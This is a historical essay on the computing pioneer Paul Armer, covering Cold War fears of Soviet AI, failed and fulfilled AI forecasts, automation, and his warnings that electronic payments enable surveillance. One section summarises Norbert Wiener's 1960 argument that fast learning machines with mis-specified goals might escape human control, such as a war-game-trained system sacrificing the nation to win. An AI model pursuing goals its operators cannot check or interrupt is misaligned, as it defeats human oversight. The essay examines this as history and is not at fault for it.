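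Others in Washington were more alarmed than Feigenbaum. Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* quotes a 1962 memo by Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, who feared that by 1970 "self-teaching computers" might be running whole groups of Soviet industries. In 1964 the CIA judged that Soviet artificial intelligence was about level with American work and would probably advance at least as fast. However, its analysts relied mainly on published Soviet literature, which was a good source on theory but a poor one on how many researchers could get time on a computer.

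The Soviet Union never took the lead that some Americans had feared. Kirtchik writes that many Soviet scientists doubted a computer could be more than a tool for human thinkers, and "artificial intelligence" became an official label in the Academy only in 1973. In 1975 the country had 30 to 35 specialists who could lead projects in the field. Pospelov counted about 250 people working in it in 1986, when the United States probably had several thousand. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because Soviet institutions classified pattern recognition and statistical learning separately. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, for example, whose theory of statistical learning later became famous abroad, did not belong to the official artificial intelligence bodies. Even so, Soviet specialists who compared themselves with the Americans in the mid-1970s thought they were level in theory but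 behind in funding, training and equipment.

The Soviets were interested in thinking machines, but Armer had little evidence that their interest threatened the United States. His case for tolerance is stronger without the appeal to a Soviet threat, because whether the research was worth doing didn't depend on whether the Soviets were ahead.

### How his expectations turned out

Armer relayed Newell and Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 the best programs still played at amateur level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later, in 1997. Friends of Wiener who worked on chess programs were more cautious and more accurate. They expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and Belle, a chess machine from Bell Laboratories, reached that level in 1983.

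Campaigne called talk of a machine champion "fatuous". He pointed out that a cyclist would win the Olympic footraces if the rules allowed bicycles. He suggested waiting until chess players had to ban mechanical aids, which they have since done. Armer's own scheme can accommodate this comparison. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so it owed its victory more to speed than to sophistication.

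The hardware forecast was half right. A brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells, and a single large AI processor now holds more than a hundred billion transistors in far less than a cubic foot. But a nerve cell does much more than a transistor and has thousands of connections to other cells. The processor's power needs are not trivial either, since it can draw about a kilowatt, while the brain runs on about 20 watts.

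Armer called it unreasonable for a critic to demand that a machine prove Fermat's last theorem, and as a test of whether machines could think at all, it was. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994, with help from Richard Taylor. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle, so a machine can now pass the kind of test the critic set, and the demand was wrong as a prediction of what machines would never do.

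### Wiener's warning

Armer cited Wiener's 1960 article but did not address its main point, that machines might escape human control. Both men believed that machines can go beyond the limitations of their designers, and Wiener concluded that this could make them dangerous.

Much of Wiener's argument rests on speed. People may be able to understand in principle everything a machine does, but working it out could take longer than the machine needs to finish the task, and by then it is too late to object. An off switch is of little use if the operator does not know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with sound muscles who cannot stand up because his limbs send no signals about their position.

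Speed matters most when the machine has the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he discovered the problem. Wiener thought that learning machines might well come to control nuclear weapons. They would have to train on war games because there could not be enough real nuclear wars to learn from. If the scoring didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score while sacrificing the nation. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

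Wiener also compared machines to slaves, but he drew a very different conclusion. He argued that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Armer thought it was a bad argument against the possibility of intelligent machines to say that a machine is an obedient slave. Wiener agreed, but he saw that the argument had also been comforting. If a machine can do more than its programmer foresaw, the programmer can no longer count on predicting what it will do.

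Wiener was not a straightforward positivist. He wrote that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better, and Feigenbaum heard him tell a packed hall in Moscow, to the loudest applause of the evening, that human creativity would always find a higher level than a machine's. Armer had more reason to worry about controlling machines, because he expected more of them in the long run and had remarked that one with human sophistication would be nearly "super-human". He probably didn't raise the subject because he was trying to win over people who thought the research would fail, and telling them that its success might be dangerous was unlikely to gain their support. When he wrote about the dangers of computers some years later, he worried about the people who would use them.

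## What did Armer warn about computers and society?

Armer told a Senate subcommittee in 1968 that he had been interested in the social effects of computing for the past six years, or since 1962, when he still headed RAND's computing department or had just left that post. He wrote first about jobs and then, for much longer, about privacy. He worried most that a payment system built for convenience would also let a government track everyone who used it.

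### Automation and jobs

In the early 1960s many Americans blamed automation for unemployment, and in 1964 Congress set up a national commission to study it. Armer was a consultant to the commission and wrote *Computer aspects of technological change, automation, and economic progress* for it (Armer, 1965). Thomas Watson Jr., the chairman of IBM, joined the commission in 1965 after another member died. According to the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*, Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM made and sold them.

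Armer also testified in person that year, and his evidence was published as *Testimony Before the Commission on Manpower, Automation and Technology* (Armer, 1965). The national commission had a different name, so he may have been addressing another body, such as California's state commission on the same subject.

Armer argued that nobody could say accurately how automation had affected jobs, not even the managers who had installed the machines. To find out, a manager would have to run the same firm over the same years without the automation, keeping everything else the same. Suppose a bank buys a computer and three years later has 10% fewer clerks. It may also have closed branches or lost customers in those years, and it might have shed even more clerks without the computer. Economists can do better by comparing many firms that automated at different times, but they still have to argue that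 the firms were otherwise alike.

Armer thought the cause of changes in employment mattered more than the changes themselves, and he rejected any remedy that would reduce society's total production. He probably reasoned that if jobs disappear because each worker produces more, society can have more than before, and deliberately making less would waste the gain. This is a good argument against cutting output just to keep people busy, but a weaker one against a shorter working week, which unions were then demanding, since people may reasonably prefer free time to more goods. Higher production also doesn't help a clerk who has lost his job unless he gets some of it.

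He ended by complaining that too few scientists worked in the public sector to keep up with change in the private sector. Three years later, he made a similar complaint about privacy research.

### The cashless and checkless society

On 6 February 1968 Armer testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Edward Long of Missouri. Hearings in 1966 and 1967 had helped to defeat a proposal to collect federal statistical records in a single data centre, and Congress was now looking at private systems as well. Armer's testimony, *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society* (1968), presented his own views rather than RAND's. It dealt with an economy in which most payments would be messages between computers, and each payment would leave a record.

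Armer began with how fast computers were changing. A person walks at about 4 miles an hour, drives at 40 and flies at more than 400, and the increase from 40 to 400 had taken some 50 years. By contrast, the electronic parts of computers were getting ten times faster about every four years. The cost of raw computing power was falling at the same rate, and the total amount of it in the United States was growing just as fast. At that rate, computing power doubles roughly every 14 months and grows more than three hundredfold in a decade.

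Armer used these figures to answer the usual economic objection, that nobody would buy a ten-cent candy bar through the system if the transaction cost ten cents to process. He expected the average cost to fall to perhaps one cent. He added that once a system handled almost every payment, what mattered was the cost of one more transaction, which might be tiny. He acknowledged that terminals and communications were not getting cheaper as quickly as computing, but he was right that the system would soon include small purchases.

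He then named four attributes that decide how far a payment system threatens privacy:

- the percentage of transactions it records, which determines how complete a picture it gives of someone's life
- how much detail about each transaction goes into the computer, since details left on a paper slip can be found only by someone who reads the slip
- how centralised the information is
- how quickly it reaches the central computer, because information about where a person is soon loses its value

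The cheques of 1968 scored low on most of these. A bank's computer could read the amount, the bank's number and the account number, but not the payee or the place, and each bank held only its own customers' records. A credit card slip often showed what the customer had bought, but little of that was typed into a computer, and most people dealt with several card companies. Armer asked the senators to imagine one universal credit card that immediately sent every purchase to a central computer. The computer would have to record who paid whom, how much and when, and the payee would reveal the place. For auditing, it would probably record something about the goods too.

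Centralisation worried Armer because it made snooping cheaper. The government already held most of the facts needed for a dossier on every citizen, but they were so scattered that assembling them would be very expensive. Remote terminals made matters worse by letting people browse files almost anonymously. An acquaintance of his had recently asked an airline employee about a friend's travel plans. The employee, trying to be helpful, typed in the friend's name and gave this stranger the whole itinerary. One of Armer's associates asked the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, for its position on this. The board replied that it had none and left the matter to the airlines.

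Armer hoped cash would never disappear, but he thought the option of using it would do little good if people seldom did. He gave the example of a husband who sees his wife's birthday present on sale two months early. The husband always pays electronically, so a sudden large cash purchase shows up on the monthly statement, and his wife wonders what he is up to. This argument depends on the system recording where the cash came from, and in 1975 Armer explicitly assumed that people would have to draw their cash from the electronic system. Even then, the bank's records would show only that the husband withdrew money, not what he bought, so cash would protect his secret better than Armer implied, although his wife could still tell he had one.

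Armer conceded that electronic payment would cost less than processing an ever-growing number of cheques, and that consumers already liked credit cards because they could carry less cash and put off paying. The payment records would make it practical to give people financial advice that saved them money, and would provide better economic statistics, which would help the economy run more efficiently. He even thought that some computer systems might protect privacy better than the paper files they replaced, partly because computers drew attention to abuses that needed regulating. He told the senators he was not absolutely against further mechanisation and only wanted them to give privacy full consideration.

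As a remedy, he proposed an organisation in the executive branch that would be responsible for privacy, as the Defense Department was for defence. He said privacy "lacks an organized constituency". A few members of Congress, the American Civil Liberties Union and some scattered scholars spoke up for it. Health researchers could apply to a government department for money, but privacy researchers had to find a private foundation. The Carnegie Corporation had paid for the outstanding work in the field, *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) by the legal scholar Alan Westin.

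Armer did not expect the market to provide privacy safeguards soon. A credit bureau sells reports on people to lenders, so the people in its files are not its customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. He thought corporations would pay to protect their own secrets, and that the computer industry would then develop safeguards others could use. But he compared this with car makers' belated interest in safety, and said the industry needed prodding from the government.

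### Records without names

The most original part of Armer's testimony was a story he told near the end. An earlier witness had described a data bank planned by the United Planning Organization, an anti-poverty agency in Washington, which would file people's records under numbers and keep their names in a separate file. This was supposed to prevent anyone from identifying a person unless the keepers of the two files conspired. Armer doubted it would, because of a salary survey he had once run.

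Armer had wanted figures on pay in the computer field and found that none existed. To protect the people in the survey, he had their employers punch the information onto cards without names. The employers sent the cards to a public accounting firm, which mixed them before passing them on, so Armer did not even see a postmark. Each card gave little besides a salary, the date and field of the person's degree, and which of three regions the person worked in. When he sorted the cards by salary and picked up the ten highest, he immediately knew the name of every person.

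This was an easy case, since a man who had run a large computing department for years was likely to know the ten best-paid people in a small field. He could not have named ten people from the middle of the pay range so readily. His second example, a description of himself, didn't depend on the person being well known. If you know that someone is 43, lives in southern California and took a bachelor's degree in 1946, you can ask the computer for everyone who fits and probably get a very short list. Anyone who knows a few harmless facts about a person can use them to find the rest, so he concluded that the real protection was to limit access to a few trustworthy people.

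Statisticians and computer scientists later studied the problem extensively under the name "re-identification". In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code could single out 87 per cent of Americans. Later estimates were lower, but still well over half.

### After RAND

At the Stanford Computation Center, Armer again ran a service that other people depended on. The centre had to cover its costs and, according to Stanford News, operated as a nonprofit business that sold time on IBM and Burroughs computers to campus programmes. He next worked at Harvard's Program on Technology and Society and also lectured at the business school.

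In 1972 he became a fellow at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, a research institute at Stanford, where he coordinated a programme on science, technology and society funded by the National Science Foundation. Much of this work was administrative. His mid-1975 correspondence, held by the Computer History Museum (1975), shows him sending the foundation copies of articles the grant had supported, including one by the political scientist Graham Allison on Henry Kissinger and arms control. He also taught in Stanford's computer science department, where one of his courses taught students from any department what a computer is and how computers affect their lives.

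His other subject in these years was how professionals' knowledge goes out of date while they are still working. At Harvard he had studied data-processing staff in 20 firms. Letters from late 1975 at the Computer History Museum (1975) show that he lectured on the subject in Osaka, Nagoya and Tokyo that December, to about 500 IBM customers, most of them managers. His host at IBM Japan wrote that Japanese managers had not concerned themselves with the problem before. Armer also agreed to speak at a psychologists' convention the following April on "Obsolescence of Knowledge: Problems for Psychology".

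Armer led the Charles Babbage Institute from 1978. It began in Palo Alto and later moved to its permanent home at the University of Minnesota. The Stanford Daily dates the move to 1981 but wrongly names the University of Michigan.

### An assignment from the KGB

Armer returned to the Senate to testify on 23 June 1975 because of television reports he thought were bad. Ford Rowan of NBC News had broadcast several stories about government computer networks, which led Senator John Tunney of California to bring forward hearings he was already planning. That September, the magazine Computers and People (1975) printed a version of Armer's testimony under the title "Computer Technology and Surveillance".

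Armer spent much of it defending networks. Rowan had said that linking almost any computers was nearly as easy as making a telephone call, which Armer called "dead wrong". Most computers at the time were not connected to any communication system. Even computers on the same network could not exchange files unless their owners had agreed on rules for doing so. Someone then had to decide whether Bill Jones in one file was William E. Jones in the other. A universal identifier would make this matching easy, so Armer warned Congress to think hard before letting the Social Security number become one.

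Armer opposed a proposed ban on connecting government computers. He preferred to treat sensitive files, such as those of the Census Bureau, like military secrets and keep them on machines that nobody could reach from outside. He also didn't want to stop research on speech recognition, although some computer scientists refused to do it. He pointed out that wiretaps produced miles of tape that were expensive to listen to, so any progress in speech recognition would also make surveillance easier. Machines now transcribe speech very cheaply, so the cost of listening no longer protects people from surveillance.

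Electronic funds transfer (EFT) was Armer's main example of a technology that would be useful for surveillance though it wasn't designed for that. A customer buying a book would hand over a card, a terminal would call the bank, and the bank would move the money to the shop's account. If every purchase over $10 went through such a system, Armer said, it would record where you were each time you made one.

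He then described an exercise from four years earlier, in which a group of experts in computers, communications and surveillance imagined they were advising the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police. They had to design a system for watching every citizen and visitor in the Soviet Union without being too obtrusive. In two days they settled on electronic funds transfer. It would do the country's accounts and supply the statistics that central planning needed, and they could think of no better way to watch people unobtrusively.

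According to a note at the end of the article, the exercise took place on 29–31 October 1971 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a foreign-policy institute then at Georgetown University in Washington. Armer does not say who led it or who else was there, but he calls the system the best "we could imagine", so he was evidently one of the experts. He also said that the social effects of computing became his main concern in 1971.

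The exercise proves less than it seems to. The experts were told to be unobtrusive, which favoured something people would use anyway over informers and checkpoints. They were also designing for a state that owned the banks. An American government would have to get the records from private companies, so Armer needed a second argument. He thought the companies might be "unable to resist pressures from government", whatever the law said. He cited the systems that already approved credit card purchases and cheques. An operator could flag an account, and the police would learn where its owner was the next time that person tried to pay. Armer had "no doubt" that this had already happened, but he gave no example.

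Better evidence came in 2010, when the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian published a Justice Department presentation about "hotwatch" orders. These require a card company to tell investigators about each new purchase by a suspect as soon as the company records it. This is the flag Armer described, though investigators use it on particular suspects rather than on everyone, as his imaginary KGB did.

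Recent readers tend to broaden his warning. Gizmodo's *1970s Researchers Predicted Debit Cards Would Be Great For Surveillance* retells the exercise, then stresses how much banks know about their customers. Economic Sociology's *Surveillance capitalism and cashless society* (2024) credits him with warning about "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour, while acknowledging that his main concern was a surveillance state. Armer wrote in the same article that he was not concerned about bankers invading his privacy. His 1968 testimony did discuss credit bureaus and airlines, but there he worried about careless disclosure and weak incentives. He did not foresee that collecting personal data would become a large industry in its own right.

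### What became of his warnings

In December 1975 Armer was appointed chairman of the committee on electronic funds transfer at AFIPS, the federation of computing societies he had once led. Congress had created a national commission on the subject, and AFIPS was disappointed that none of the commission's members came from computing. It intended Armer's committee to supply the missing expertise.

In a letter that month, he also commented on a bill to restrict surveillance by federal officials. He objected that it covered only "wire or oral" communications, and asked whether that made it all right to intercept microwave, radio or laser transmissions. He suggested dropping the adjectives so that new technology would not make the law obsolete. He also asked why the bill left out private detectives and state and local government employees. Congress dealt with part of the first problem in 1986,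 when it extended the wiretapping law to electronic communications.

The national commission made 19 recommendations on privacy in 1977, including one that nobody should use electronic payment to monitor people's location or behavior. *Selected Electronic Funds Transfer Issues* (1982), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found the recommendations largely unmet, and no law yet dealt with the use of payment systems for surveillance. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 required federal agencies, with some exceptions, to notify customers before obtaining their bank records, and gave customers 10 to 14 days to respond. The act did not cover state and local governments or private companies.

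OTA also listed what a government would need to watch people through their payments. The system would have to handle a significant share of all transactions, capture enough detail and work in real time, which are three of Armer's four attributes. Instead of the fourth, centralisation, OTA listed two practical conditions. The companies would have to cooperate, willingly or not, and the method would have to be cheaper or easier than the alternatives. These additions are useful because a government that can compel every bank to answer does not need to keep all the records in one place.

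By Armer's measures, payment in the United States has moved a long way towards his extreme case. Cash made up about 14 per cent of consumer payments by number in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's annual survey. Approval takes seconds, but the records are still spread across thousands of banks, although a few card networks handle most card purchases. Banks usually see where a customer shopped and how much they spent, but not what they bought, which the shop's computer records.

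His point about seldom-used cash now applies to many people. The Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 41 per cent of Americans used no cash for their purchases in a typical week. Large cash transactions were already conspicuous when he published the KGB exercise, because rules based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report those of more than $10,000 to the government.

Congress has never created the body Armer asked for in 1968. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (Ware, 1973), the report of a government committee chaired by his old colleague Willis Ware, proposed a code of practice for all automated records, public and private, with civil and criminal penalties. The Privacy Act of 1974 limited what federal agencies could do with their own files. The Federal Trade Commission now pursues companies that mislead people about their data, but it also has to police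 mergers, advertising and fraud. By 2025 about twenty states had passed general consumer privacy laws, but Congress had not.
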